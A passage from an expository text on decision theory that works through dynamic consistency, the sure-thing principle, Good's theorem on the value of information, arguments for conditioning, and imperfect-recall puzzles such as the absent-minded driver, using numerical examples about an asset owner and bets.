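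Kovach studies an agent who moves only part of the way from her prior probabilities to the conditioned ones. Suppose the owner gives her prior a weight of 0.8. After an unfavourable report, her confidence that the asset is good is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. Holding then seems to be worth 44, so she keeps an asset she had planned to sell. She will also hold after good news, so her behaviour is worth only 50, compared with 60 for her plan.

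A different owner could reach the same 0.44 without being inconsistent. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study agents who doubt whether a source is as informative as it claims to be. Suppose this owner thinks there is a 20% chance that the report has its advertised accuracy and an 80% chance that its author tossed a coin. An unfavourable report then has probability 0.44 if the asset is good and 0.56 if it is bad. Conditioning on it leaves her 44% confident in the asset, so she holds. She had also planned to hold, because by her prior probabilities holding contributes 22 in that branch and selling contributes 20. Dynamic consistency requires her earlier and later probabilities to fit each other, but it doesn't require either to match the report's real accuracy.

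### The sure-thing principle

The axiom lets us infer a preference within one branch from a preference between whole plans. Savage's *sure-thing principle* allows an inference in the opposite direction. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. In general, if a person would prefer *f* to *g* whether he learned that *B* is true or that *B* is false, he should prefer *f* to *g* now.

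Under the four conditions, this follows from adding the branch contributions. If buying contributes more than not buying in each branch, it contributes more in total. The asset owner can't use the principle to decide in advance whether to hold or sell, because each act is better after one of the reports. Savage admits that people can seldom decide this way, though he knows of no comparable principle that people accept so readily.

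He didn't adopt the principle as an axiom, since it relies on the notion of knowing something, which his theory leaves undefined. He replaced it with a postulate, P2, about acts that have the same consequences outside an event. *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* says that the differences between two such acts within the event must determine the preference, whatever their shared consequences are. If the owner would hold on good news, she prefers selling on bad news to holding by 60 to 50. P2 requires the same preference if she would sell on good news, and she has it, by 40 to 30.

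Savage derives the main result of this section from P2 and a complete ordering of acts. Someone who will learn whether *B* is true before choosing between *f* and *g* has four plans, just as the owner does. Savage shows that a best plan can assign *g* to *B* if and only if *g* is at least as good as *f* given *B*. He proves this without using any numbers, before introducing probabilities, so the agreement between planning and later choice doesn't depend on how we scale utilities or on dividing by P(e).

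The principle can fail if the act affects the event. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, discusses a counterexample by Richard Jeffrey, who changes the election to one for mayor and supposes that buying the property would help the Democrat win. Pearl adds that the businessman thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster. Suppose that buying is worth −90 and not buying −100 if the Democrat wins, and that buying is worth 20 and not buying 10 if the Republican wins. Buying is better by 10 either way. But if buying raises the Democrat's chances from 0.1 to 0.9, its expected utility is −79, against −1 for not buying.

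Jeffrey's remedy was to restrict the principle to cases where the states are independent of the acts. Pearl considers this too strict, because it also excludes cases where an act and a state are correlated but the act doesn't influence the state. He requires only that the event be equally probable whichever act the agent performs, so that both averages use the same weights.

Equal weights are enough for the sure-thing principle, but the first of the four conditions is stricter because it applies to each state separately. Suppose whoever writes the report can tell what the owner means to do if it is unfavourable, and writes an unfavourable report for good assets if she means to hold and for bad assets if she means to sell. The report is unfavourable with probability 0.5 in both cases. In this branch, planning to hold contributes 0.5 × 100 = 50 and planning to sell contributes 0.5 × 40 = 20.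 But an owner who means to sell will infer from an unfavourable report that her asset is bad. She will then value holding at 0 and selling at 40, and she cannot tell from these posterior values that planning to hold was better.

### Choosing with or without updating

When all four conditions hold, an agent will choose the same acts whether she conditions on what she learns or keeps her prior probabilities. If two acts tie in a branch, she may choose either, and information that she thought impossible remains an exception. After an unfavourable report, an owner who conditions compares 20 with 40, and one who doesn't compares the branch contributions, 10 and 20, so both sell.

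The second owner still uses the report. She has to read it to know which instruction in her plan applies, and she counts only the states in which the report is unfavourable. An owner who ignored the report would compare 50 with 40 and keep the asset.

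## Whether to seek information and whether to condition on it

So far we have assumed that the asset owner reads the report. Suppose instead that she can hold or sell without reading it, and that reading it would cost her nothing. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking first never lowers the prior expected utility of an agent in her position, provided she will condition on what she learns and then choose the best act.

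### Good's theorem

If the owner chooses now, she has to pick one act for both reports. By the law of total expectation, the best she can do is

V(choose now) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e)

where maxₐ is an instruction to take the act *a* that makes the following number largest. If she reads first, she can pick a different act for each report:

V(read first) = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e)

In each branch, the best act for that branch is worth at least as much as the act she would have chosen without reading. This holds in every branch, so it also holds when the branches are added up, and V(read first) is at least as great as V(choose now). As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two values are equal only if there is an act that is best after every report she might receive.

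For the owner, choosing now is worth the familiar 50, and reading first is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the proof to a choice of tax policy by a government that wants the largest possible total income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that is best for it. Since everyone lives in exactly one state, choosing state by state can't produce a lower total income than the uniform regime.

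Both 50 and 60 are prior expected utilities. The owner calculates the 60 from posterior values, but she weights them by the probabilities she now gives to the two reports, so the 60 averages over the same possibilities as the 50. The chance of ending up with only 40 is no reason to refuse to read the report, since leaving it unread doesn't make it favourable.

Frank Ramsey had found a version of the theorem in the 1920s. His manuscript, published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990), uses a graph that we can redraw for the asset. Let *p* be the owner's probability that the asset is good. Her best option is worth 40 if *p* is below 0.4, because she will sell, and 100*p* if *p* is higher. The graph of this value against *p* is flat up to 0.4 and then climbs to 100. Its height is 50 at her present *p* of 0.5. The report will move her to 0.2, where the height is 40, or to 0.8,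 where it is 80. A straight line between those two points has a height of 60 at 0.5, and the gap of 10 is the value of the report. A graph that only bends upwards never rises above a line joining two of its points, so the gap can't be negative.

The graph makes it easy to see how little the theorem needs. It doesn't matter what sort of event moves the owner to 0.2 or 0.8, so long as her possible later probabilities average out to her present one. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making anything certain, such as a glimpse of a cloth in bad light. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, goes further and drops every assumption about the evidence except one, which he calls condition M:

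P(q | her later probability for q is x) = x

An agent who satisfies this condition trusts her coming change of mind. Her confidence that the asset is good, given that she will later be 80% confident of it, is already 80%. In Skyrms's example, Ulysses fails the condition, this time because of his beliefs and not his tastes. He expects the sirens to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but he doesn't think the rocks any safer on the supposition that he will be convinced.

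### When looking changes more than beliefs

The proof uses the same EU(a | e) whether or not she looks, so it assumes that looking changes neither the available acts nor their outcomes. Information that carries no fee can therefore still fail to be "free" in this sense. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, lights it to make sure it is dry, which uses it up. Schwarz describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but who would spoil the novel by reading a summary of its plot.

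Looking can also make someone worse off because of how other people respond to it. Two neighbours each own an asset. They know that one asset will pay $10,000 and the other nothing, but they have no idea which. Each neighbour's utility for a sum of money is the square root of the number of dollars. Without a contract, the first neighbour has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50. If they sign a contract to share the proceeds equally, each is sure to get $5,000, which has a utility of about 70.7.

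Suppose someone offers the first neighbour a free test that would tell her which asset is the good one. If the second neighbour sees her take it, he won't sign, because she would then want to share only if her own asset were worthless. Her expected utility with the test would go back to 50, so she should turn the test down. If she could take it in secret, she would keep her asset if it were good and share it if it were bad, and her expected utility would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70.7, or about 85.4.

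The test would teach her the same thing whether or not her neighbour is watching, but if the neighbour is watching, she loses the insurance contract. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that early information can destroy insurance in this way. This doesn't contradict Good's proof, because the proof assumes that the same acts are available before and after the test, and here they are not.

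In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reliable predictor responds in advance to whether an agent will look out of the window. The agent must choose between a black box and a white one, and she may look to see whether it is raining. If the predictor expected her to look, he put $1 in the black box. If he didn't, he put $2 in the white box. He left the other box empty. She thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which has an expected value of $1 by her present probabilities. If she looks, she will become confident that he predicted this and will take the black box, which has an expected value of only 50 cents by the same probabilities, so she shouldn't look.

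When she looks out of the window, the relevant thing she learns is that she is someone who looked, not what the weather is. The list of possible answers to "is it raining?" omits this. The calculation also assumes that her credence stays at 50% while she decides whether to look, because looking can't change what is in the boxes. Some decision theorists would reject that assumption.

### Paying to avoid evidence

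The dispute concerns which probabilities belong in the expected-utility formula. In *evidential decision theory*, an agent weighs the outcomes of an act by their probabilities given that she performs it. In *causal decision theory*, she keeps her present probabilities for everything that the act can't affect. The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which the agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential decision theorist takes one box, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. A causal decision theorist takes both, since her choice can't affect what is in the opaque box and she gets $1,000 more whatever it contains.

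Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) add an offer to Newcomb's problem in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Before the agent chooses, the experimenters will show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1 not to. An agent who knows that she follows evidential decision theory will pay. If she saw the contents, taking both boxes would no longer be evidence about them, so she would take both whatever she saw. Suppose that the predictor is right about her final choice 99% of the time and that her utility is the amount of money she ends up with.

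| | What she will do | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Let them show her | Take both boxes | 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Pay $1 not to see | Take one box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $989,999 |

Good's proof uses the same P(e) in both formulas. For this agent, the probability that the box is empty is 0.99 if she will look and 0.01 if she won't, so the two sums have different weights.

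A causal decision theorist wouldn't pay, because she will take both boxes anyway. Skyrms argued that the theorem holds in causal decision theory generally, as long as the evidence changes neither the value of the outcomes nor the chance that an act will produce them in a given state. Schwarz thinks this argument is unsound and offers the boxes and the window as a counterexample. He seems to be right that the possible evidence has to include everything the agent would learn by looking, and that the act of looking may then itself provide evidence.

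Paying the dollar isn't obviously foolish. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the agent is paying to guard against a later choice she now disapproves of, and that she would rather commit to taking one box for free if she could. They consider another case more damaging. Captors have already tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture their prisoner, John (tails), or release him (heads). In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

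If John doesn't pay, a red light leaves him 90% confident of tails. If he pays, a red light is weaker evidence, because he might have rigged it, so he is somewhat less confident that he will be tortured. An evidential decision theorist who cares enough about avoiding torture therefore pays, even though the coin has already landed and no later choice depends on what he believes. The argument depends on an assumption about how John should treat a red light when he can't tell which round he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one theory of such evidence, paying would not make him less confident of tails.

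### Doubts about the later self

Good also assumed that the agent will condition on what she learns and then choose well. Skyrms describes two agents who won't. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that will make him condition on the opposite of whatever he observes. The other is a compulsive loser who conditions correctly and then picks the worst act. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that the assumption is stronger than it looks, because the agent has to be *certain* that she will condition. Someone who always conditions, but who thinks there is some chance that a stroke or a lapse will prevent it, doesn't meet this requirement.

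The owner might read the report backwards, selling on good news and holding on bad news, which is worth 30. If she gives this a probability of *q*, reading is worth 60 − 30*q*. Holding regardless is worth 50, so she should not read the report if *q* is more than a third. When there is less to gain from the information, a smaller doubt is enough to make reading the worse choice. With an offer of only 21 from the buyer, reading is worth 50.5 if she gets it right and 20.5 if she gets it backwards. She should then not read the report if *q* is more than 1/60.

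Some decision theorists reject rivals to expected-utility theory because an agent who follows them may turn down free information. Neth replies that this argument would also count against expected-utility theory, since an expected-utility maximiser with reasonable doubts about her own future reasoning may turn down free information too.

Ahmed and Salow describe someone who conditions perfectly and still does worse by looking. A clock has no markings, and its single hand points to one of 60 positions. With a glance, she can tell where the hand is only to within one position, so if it points to 52 she learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. For 60 cents she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, she gives each a probability of one half and buys neither. After a glance at 52, two of the three remaining possibilities are odd, so a bet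 on odd seems to be worth about 67 cents. She buys it and loses the 60 cents she would have kept by not looking. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, because the positions on either side of an even one are odd, and vice versa.

She runs into trouble because she conditions on too little. She gets the evidence "51, 52 or 53" only when the hand is at 52, so if she conditioned on having received that evidence, she would know the exact position. Ahmed and Salow hold that she can't do this, because people don't always know what their evidence is, and no one could learn the exact position from a glance at an unmarked clock. They admit that it is also natural to think people can always tell what their evidence is. Anyone who insists on this can keep Good's theorem for the clock, but must give a different account of what she learns from her glance.

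Good's theorem covers only a single observation followed by a choice, and Skyrms warns against applying it repeatedly. If free information were always available and the decision could always wait, an agent who accepted every free observation would never act. Never choosing isn't one of the options that Good compared.

### Arguments for conditioning as a rule

Good assumed that the agent conditions on what she learns and asked whether she should seek information. We can also assume that she seeks it and ask how she should revise her probabilities. An *updating rule* specifies how her probabilities would change in response to each piece of evidence she might receive, and conditioning is one of many such rules.

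P. M. Brown showed in 1976 that an agent who will use her new probabilities to make a choice maximizes her prior expected utility by conditioning. Conditioning leads her to the act with the highest EU(a | e), which is also the act with the largest branch contribution, so no other rule can lead her to a better one.

A faulty updating rule does not always lead the owner to a worse choice. Suppose she overreacts to an unfavourable report and becomes only 10% confident that the asset is good, when conditioning would make her 20% confident. At an offer of 40 she sells either way, so if she knew that this would be the offer, she would have no practical reason to care which confidence she moved to. At an offer of 15, she values the asset at 10 and sells it, although its expected value given the report is 20. Her expected utility before the report is then 47.5, compared with 50 if she conditions.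 For every rule that departs from conditioning after some evidence with positive probability, there is some decision in which she would expect the rule to do worse than conditioning.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave a parallel argument in 2006 that doesn't mention acts at all. They scored probabilities by how close they come to the truth. One common score penalises a probability *x* by (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and by x² if it is false. If the owner's probability for a good asset, given an unfavourable report, is *p*, then the penalty she expects for adopting *x* after that report is

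p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

which is smallest when *x* = *p*. With *p* at 0.2, she expects a penalty of 0.16 if she conditions, 0.17 if she overreacts and moves to 0.1, and 0.25 if she stays at 0.5. The argument works for any score that is *strictly proper*, which means that anyone who holds a given probability expects that probability, and no other, to score best.

It also bears on the owner who keeps her probabilities at 50% and rescales her utilities. She makes the same choices as an owner who conditions, so Brown's argument can't show that she is doing anything wrong. But her expected inaccuracy is higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.16 for the owner who conditions.

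The *Dutch strategy argument*, due to David Lewis, uses bets. Suppose an owner will become 44% confident that the asset is good after an unfavourable report, where conditioning would give 20%. A bookmaker knows this, but knows no more than she does about what the report contains. He makes two deals with her beforehand. He buys a ticket from her for 20 that pays 100 if the asset is good, with the sale cancelled if the report is favourable. He also bets her 12 at even odds that the report will be favourable. Both deals are fair by her present probabilities. If the report is unfavourable, he sells her an identical ticket for 44, which she then considers fair as well.

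| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Even bet on the report | −12 | +12 |
| Ticket sold for 20 and bought back for 44 | 0 | −24 |
| Total | −12 | −12 |

She loses 12 whatever happens, and the two tickets cancel, so it makes no difference whether the asset is good. With slightly better prices, each deal would look favourable to her and she would still be sure to lose. An owner who conditions on the report avoids this sure loss. She accepts a bet after the report only if she would have accepted it beforehand, on condition that the report came out that way. The whole package of bets therefore has a prior expected utility of at least zero, which would be impossible if it lost in every state.

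### What the arguments assume

All three arguments assume that the agent becomes certain of her evidence, that she gave it a positive probability beforehand, and that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will be true. The last assumption does not hold in the unmarked clock case. The bookmaker's argument also assumes that utilities add up across bets.

Neth credits Richard Pettigrew with observing that the standard arguments also make a less obvious assumption, *deterministic updating*, which means that the agent's rule allows exactly one response to each piece of evidence. Suppose the owner's rule lets her move to either 10% or 30% after an unfavourable report. She never conditions, since that would take her to 20%, but the bookmaker can no longer be sure of his profit. If he buys the ticket for 20 and she moves to 30%, he sells it back for 30 and gains 10. If she moves to 10%,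 he can get only 10 for it.

No other set of bets would guarantee him a profit either. She is safe from a guaranteed loss whenever every permitted response makes her certain of the evidence and her prior is a weighted average of all the permitted responses, with positive weights. In the example, 10% and 30% average to the 20% that conditioning requires. The condition is so easy to meet that the bookmaker's argument can't rule out any single response to the report that makes her certain of it. Even the owner who moves to 44% would avoid a guaranteed loss if her rule had also allowed 10%.

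How we score such a rule determines whether the other two arguments exclude it. If she will toss a coin to decide between 10% and 30%, the natural method is to average over the toss. She then expects a penalty of 0.17, compared with 0.16 for conditioning, so she should condition. But if she will follow a hunch, she may have no opinion about which way it will go or how it is connected with the asset. Her prior allows the hunch to be informative, with the asset good 10% of the time when she feels gloomy and 30% of the time when she doesn't. On that assumption she expects a penalty of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.15, which is lower than the 0.16 she expects from conditioning on the report alone.

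An owner with an informative hunch is in effect conditioning on both the report and the hunch. That seems a reasonable defence of experienced judgement, but not of tossing a coin. If a rule merely permits two responses, we can't tell from the rule whether she is following an informative hunch or choosing as if by coin toss. Someone who wants to prove that she must condition has to rule out the possibility that she is following such a hunch.

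### Whether the plan binds the later self

If every assumption holds, the owner has shown, before reading the report, that she should plan to condition. To conclude that she should be 20% confident after reading it, she also needs the premise that she is required to carry out the plan she had reason to make.

If the owner has read the unfavourable report and is 44% confident, repeating the accuracy calculation with her new probability gives an expected penalty of about 0.25 for staying at 44% and about 0.30 for moving to 20%. Strict propriety, which made conditioning look best from the earlier standpoint, also makes any probability look best to whoever now holds it. Brown's calculation also reverses, because she now expects holding to be worth 44, while selling brings 40.

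The bookmaker's argument relies less openly on the earlier self's point of view, because the loss of 12 is a loss whichever probabilities are used. But the fault lies in the combination of the earlier and later probabilities, and the loss doesn't show which of them to change. By the time the owner is 44% confident that the asset is good, she has already sold the first ticket, so she owes 100 if it is. Paying 44 to cancel that debt looks fair to her, and refusing wouldn't look any better.

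She does have a reason to be uneasy, though it doesn't come from the plan. If she still thinks a bad asset is four times as likely as a good one to get an unfavourable report, 44% is right only if she was about 76% confident that the asset was good before reading it. She was 50% confident, and the report is all she has learned since. To hold 44%, she must therefore revise her view of the report's reliability or decide that her starting point was wrong, and she has learned nothing that supports either. An owner who keeps both judgements arrives at 20% without consulting any plan.

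This reply is not available to an agent who can't remember where she started. Schwarz's *Shangri La Variations* describes a traveller who can reach Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. She has come by the mountains and knows it. Once she passes through the gate, her beliefs about her route will no longer depend on what she believed before. They can depend only on what she sees when she arrives, which would be the same whichever way she came. Before she enters, she can choose how she will respond to what she sees. If she wants her later beliefs to be as accurate as possible, she should arrange to be confident that she came by the mountains, whatever she sees.

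The arrangement would make her just as confident if she had come by the sea, but she knows she didn't. In another version, she has to choose the arrangement before a coin toss decides her route. The table gives her expected penalty for two arrangements, using the same score as before and treating her knowledge of her route as certain.

| Probability of the mountains on arrival | Judged on the mountain path | Judged before the toss |
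|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best arrangement thus depends on what she knows when she makes it. Schwarz thinks that only the second row describes a rational belief on arrival, because he judges a response to evidence from a standpoint that includes no information about how the world happens to be. On this view, the traveller on the mountain path should plan to update irrationally. If he is right, a response can have the best expected accuracy according to the earlier self without being rational for the later self.

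Someone who relies on the accuracy argument can answer that Shangri La is a special case, because the gate leaves the traveller no rule that would make her new belief depend on her old one. The asset owner can still use such rules, including conditioning. One might also doubt that the confident traveller is irrational. Schwarz himself says that she still knows which way she came, because her belief is true and she formed it on impeccable grounds, even if she no longer has any evidence for it. Whether she is rational then depends on whether we judge a belief by the believer's current evidence or by the policy that produced it.

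Someone inside the gate offers to sell the traveller a ticket for 70 that pays 100 if she came by the mountains. Her earlier self would want her to buy it. If she arrives thinking the two routes equally likely, she will value the ticket at 50 and refuse, and she can't discover the mistake from anything she sees or works out in Shangri La.

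## How the absent-minded driver values his own plan

The traveller in Shangri La can't tell which way she came, and the absent-minded driver can't tell whether he has already passed an exit. The driver's case doesn't meet the condition that the agent chooses only once. The value he puts on a plan can change even though he keeps the plan and nothing unexpected happens.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (utility 0), and the second leads home (utility 4). If he passes both, he can't turn back and has to spend the night at a motel (utility 1). He knows that he is absent-minded, but he has no notebook or other device for keeping count of the exits.

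Since he can't tell the exits apart, his plan has to give the same instruction at both. If he plans to leave, he gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he gets 1. Neither plan takes him home. He can do better with a biased coin that he tosses afresh at each exit. Let *p* be the probability that it tells him to continue. He gets home if it tells him to continue and then to leave, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and he ends up at the motel with probability *p*². The prior expected utility of the plan is

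V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

A fair coin gives him 1.25. The best value of *p* is 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

An expected-utility maximiser normally gains nothing by randomising. If the driver could make this choice only once per trip, V would be a straight line in *p*, which is never higher in the middle than at both ends. But he may toss the coin twice, so V contains *p*² and its graph is a curve. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with proving in 1957 that randomising at the moment of choice can beat every fixed instruction only if the agent is absent-minded.

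### From 4/3 to 8/5

Suppose the driver settles on *p* = 2/3 and reaches an exit. We can ask what the plan is worth to him now, leaving aside whether he should change it. If he is at the first exit, the whole trip is still ahead of him and the plan is worth 4/3. If he is at the second, he will get home with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3, so the plan is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. Any chance that he is at the second exit therefore seems to raise the plan's value above 4/3.

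To work out that chance, Piccione and Rubinstein imagine him making the trip many times. The probability that he is at the first exit is then the share of all his exit visits that are to the first exit. This is *frequency weighting*. The table shows what he can expect from 90 trips.

| Where the trip ends | Trips | Utility | Visits to an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Home | 20 | 4 | 40 |
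| Motel | 40 | 1 | 80 |
| Total | 90 | | 150 |

He reaches the first exit on all 90 trips and the second on 60 of them. The probability that he is at the first exit is therefore 90/150, or 3/5, and the value of his plan is 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5.

The driver's valuation of his plan can change when he reaches an exit, even though he was certain to reach one. The law of total expectation would rule this out if exactly one of the possible pieces of information were going to arrive, but "I am at the first exit" and "I am at the second exit" can both come true on the same trip, at different times. From the bar, their probabilities are 1 and 2/3, which sum to 5/3. Frequency weighting divides both by 5/3 to bring the total to one. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this rescaling resembles Bayes' formula only in notation.

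One might say that the driver learns that he is now at an exit. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) attributes his new valuation to learning that his circumstances have changed, although he had expected the change all along.

The table also shows where the extra value comes from. The 90 trips have a total utility of 20 × 4 + 40 × 1 = 120, or 4/3 per trip. To get the value at an exit, we average over the 150 visits instead, giving each visit the utility of its trip. Trips that end at home or the motel count twice because they contain two visits, while trips to the disastrous area count once. The total is now 40 × 4 + 80 × 1 = 240, or 8/5 per visit.

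Average class size behaves the same way. If a school has one class of 10 and one of 30, the average size is 20 when taken over classes and 25 when taken over pupils. Both figures are correct, and switching from the first to the second does not mean that the classes have grown.

The driver values his plan more at an exit than at the bar because his longer trips are better, bringing him 2 on average while the short ones bring 0. If the disastrous area had a utility of 2 instead of 0, the same plan would be worth 2 in both places. If it had a utility of 5, the plan's value would fall from 3 at the bar to 2.6 at an exit. A driver who always continues values his plan at 1 in both places, because he can make only one kind of trip.

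### An offer to end the trip

*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997), a reply to critics, discusses what Grove and Halpern called the "expectation paradox". Suppose someone offers the driver 4/3 to give up the trip. At the bar, he would consider this a fair price. At an exit, he would refuse because he now values the trip at 8/5, even though he already knew at the bar that he would reach an exit.

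Judged from the bar, he would lose nothing by refusing 4/3, since the trip is worth 4/3 anyway. But suppose he is offered 1.5 at every exit. He is certain to reach the first exit, so a plan to accept is worth 1.5 from the bar, which is 1/6 more than he can expect from driving on with his coin. If he expects to refuse at every exit, however, frequency weighting again gives the trip a value of 1.6, so he refuses 1.5 and averages only 4/3.

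If he expected to accept, however, he would conclude that he was at the first exit, since he would never get as far as the second. Driving on from the first exit is worth only 4/3, so accepting would look better. Whichever choice he expects to make therefore looks better to him, and he can't use his calculation at the exit to decide which to expect. At the bar he doesn't have this problem, because he can compare 1.5 with 4/3.

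The driver who refuses mistakenly treats a loss per visit as a loss per trip. Compared with refusing everywhere, accepting only at the first exit would gain him 1/6 per trip. Accepting only at the second would lose him 1/2 on two thirds of his trips, or 1/3 per trip. Adding these effects gives a loss of 1/6 per trip. With an average of 5/3 visits per trip, that is 0.1 per visit, which equals the gap between 1.5 and 1.6. But the sum isn't the effect of accepting at both exits, because a driver who accepts at the first never reaches the second.

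### Letting each trip keep its probability

To resolve the paradox, Grove and Halpern considered pairs, each made up of a complete trip and a place on it. The driver at an exit is uncertain which pair is his. They compared two ways of assigning probabilities to the pairs. *Frequency weighting* gives every pair the full prior probability of its trip, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Outcome weighting* divides each trip's prior probability equally among the exits on it.

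| Trip | Present exit | Frequency weighting | Outcome weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | First | 3/15 | 3/9 |
| Home | First | 2/15 | 1/9 |
| Home | Second | 2/15 | 1/9 |
| Motel | First | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Motel | Second | 4/15 | 2/9 |

Under outcome weighting, the two pairs for home have a total probability of 2/9, the same as at the bar, and the two for the motel have 4/9. The plan is worth 4 × 2/9 + 1 × 4/9 = 4/3. This valuation agrees with the one at the bar for any plan and any utilities, as long as every trip passes an exit. The driver offered 1.5 would now accept, even if he had expected to refuse. Under frequency weighting, home has a probability of 4/15 and the motel 8/15, and the value is 8/5 as before.

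Piccione and Rubinstein had described outcome weighting in their original paper. They adopted frequency weighting but had no firm view about which is right. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls frequency weighting "generalized thirding" and outcome weighting "generalized double halving". These names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. "Thirders" say that when she wakes she should be one third confident of heads, and "halfers" say one half. A driver who decides by tossing a fair coin is in much the same position, because he visits one exit if his first toss comes up "leave" and two if it doesn't.

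Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the comparison. *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver* interprets the driver's case as support for thirders, while Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox disappears if the driver is a halfer. But Schwarz shows that a halfer driver has to change more than the probability of being at the first exit. Outcome weighting puts that probability at 2/3. With the earlier values of 4/3 at the first exit and 2 at the second, the plan is then worth 14/9, which is still more than 4/3. The plan's value at the first exit has to be 1 for the total to equal 4/3.

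In the table, the three pairs at the first exit have probabilities of 3/9, 1/9 and 2/9, so half of their total belongs to the trip that leaves there. Supposing he is at the first exit, the driver must therefore think it only 50% likely that his coin will tell him to continue, even though he knows that its bias towards continuing is 2/3 and he hasn't tossed it yet. In general, if the coin has bias *p* towards continuing, he must give continuing a probability of *p*/(2 − *p*), supposing he is at the first exit.

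Schwarz accepts this because it lets the driver's overall confidence that he continues at the first exit stay at 2/3. But it has a consequence that seems hard to accept. If a passer-by truthfully tells the driver that he is at the first exit, and he conditions on this, the trip drops in value from 4/3 to 1. Yet he now knows exactly where he is and has the whole trip ahead of him, just as he did at the bar, where he valued it at 4/3. Frequency weighting gives the right value, 4/3, once he knows he is at the first exit.

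Piccione and Rubinstein raise a different problem for outcome weighting. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone passes one checkpoint (heads) or two (tails), and she can't tell the checkpoints apart. At each one, she can take a bet that wins her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. Under outcome weighting, she is 50% confident of heads, so the bet seems to be worth 5 cents and she takes it every time. But when the coin lands tails, she takes it twice and loses $2, so on average she loses 45 cents per trip. Under frequency weighting, she is only one third confident of heads and turns the bet down.

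She could keep outcome weighting and still avoid the loss by remembering that she bets twice if the coin lands tails. Her calculation would then be 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.45. She mistakenly combined the probability of a whole trip with the stakes of a single visit. The driver who refused 1.5 made the opposite mistake by using an average over visits to decide something that can happen only once per trip.

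### The forgetful passenger

An average over visits is the right guide when the gains from each visit add up. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) gives the example of a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. The passenger has no control over the car, can't tell the intersections apart and can't remember whether he has passed one. Before the trip starts and again at each intersection, someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car stays on the highway past both intersections.

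At the start, the car has a 1/4 chance of passing both intersections. The ticket is worth $25, so the passenger would expect to lose $5 by buying it, and he refuses. At an intersection, frequency weighting gives a probability of 2/3 that he is at the first and 1/3 that he is at the second. The chance of passing both is 1/4 from the first and 1/2 from the second, so the overall chance is now 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The ticket is now worth about $33.33, so he buys it.

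A passenger who buys a ticket at "an intersection" buys one at every intersection he reaches, so he may buy more than one. This is not the same as buying a single ticket at the start, even though he knew then that he would reach the first intersection and buy a ticket there.

| Where the car leaves | Probability | Tickets bought | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intersection | 1/2 | 1 | −$30 |
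| Second intersection | 1/4 | 2 | −$60 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 2 | +$140 |

This plan has an expected value of −15 − 15 + 35 = $5, even when judged from the start. A ticket at the first intersection loses $5 on average. A ticket at the second gains $20, and he gets there half the time, so it adds $10. He can't buy at the second intersection without also buying at the first, but the two tickets together are worth buying. Buying another at the start would lose a further $5 on average.

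His two calculations agree, because he expects to gain $3.33 per visit and make 1.5 visits per trip, which comes to $5 per trip. A ticket's value rises from $25 at the start to $33.33 on the road, but the passenger has no reason to regret refusing one earlier. Aumann and colleagues conclude that he isn't inconsistent, because buying at the start and buying on the road are different purchases.

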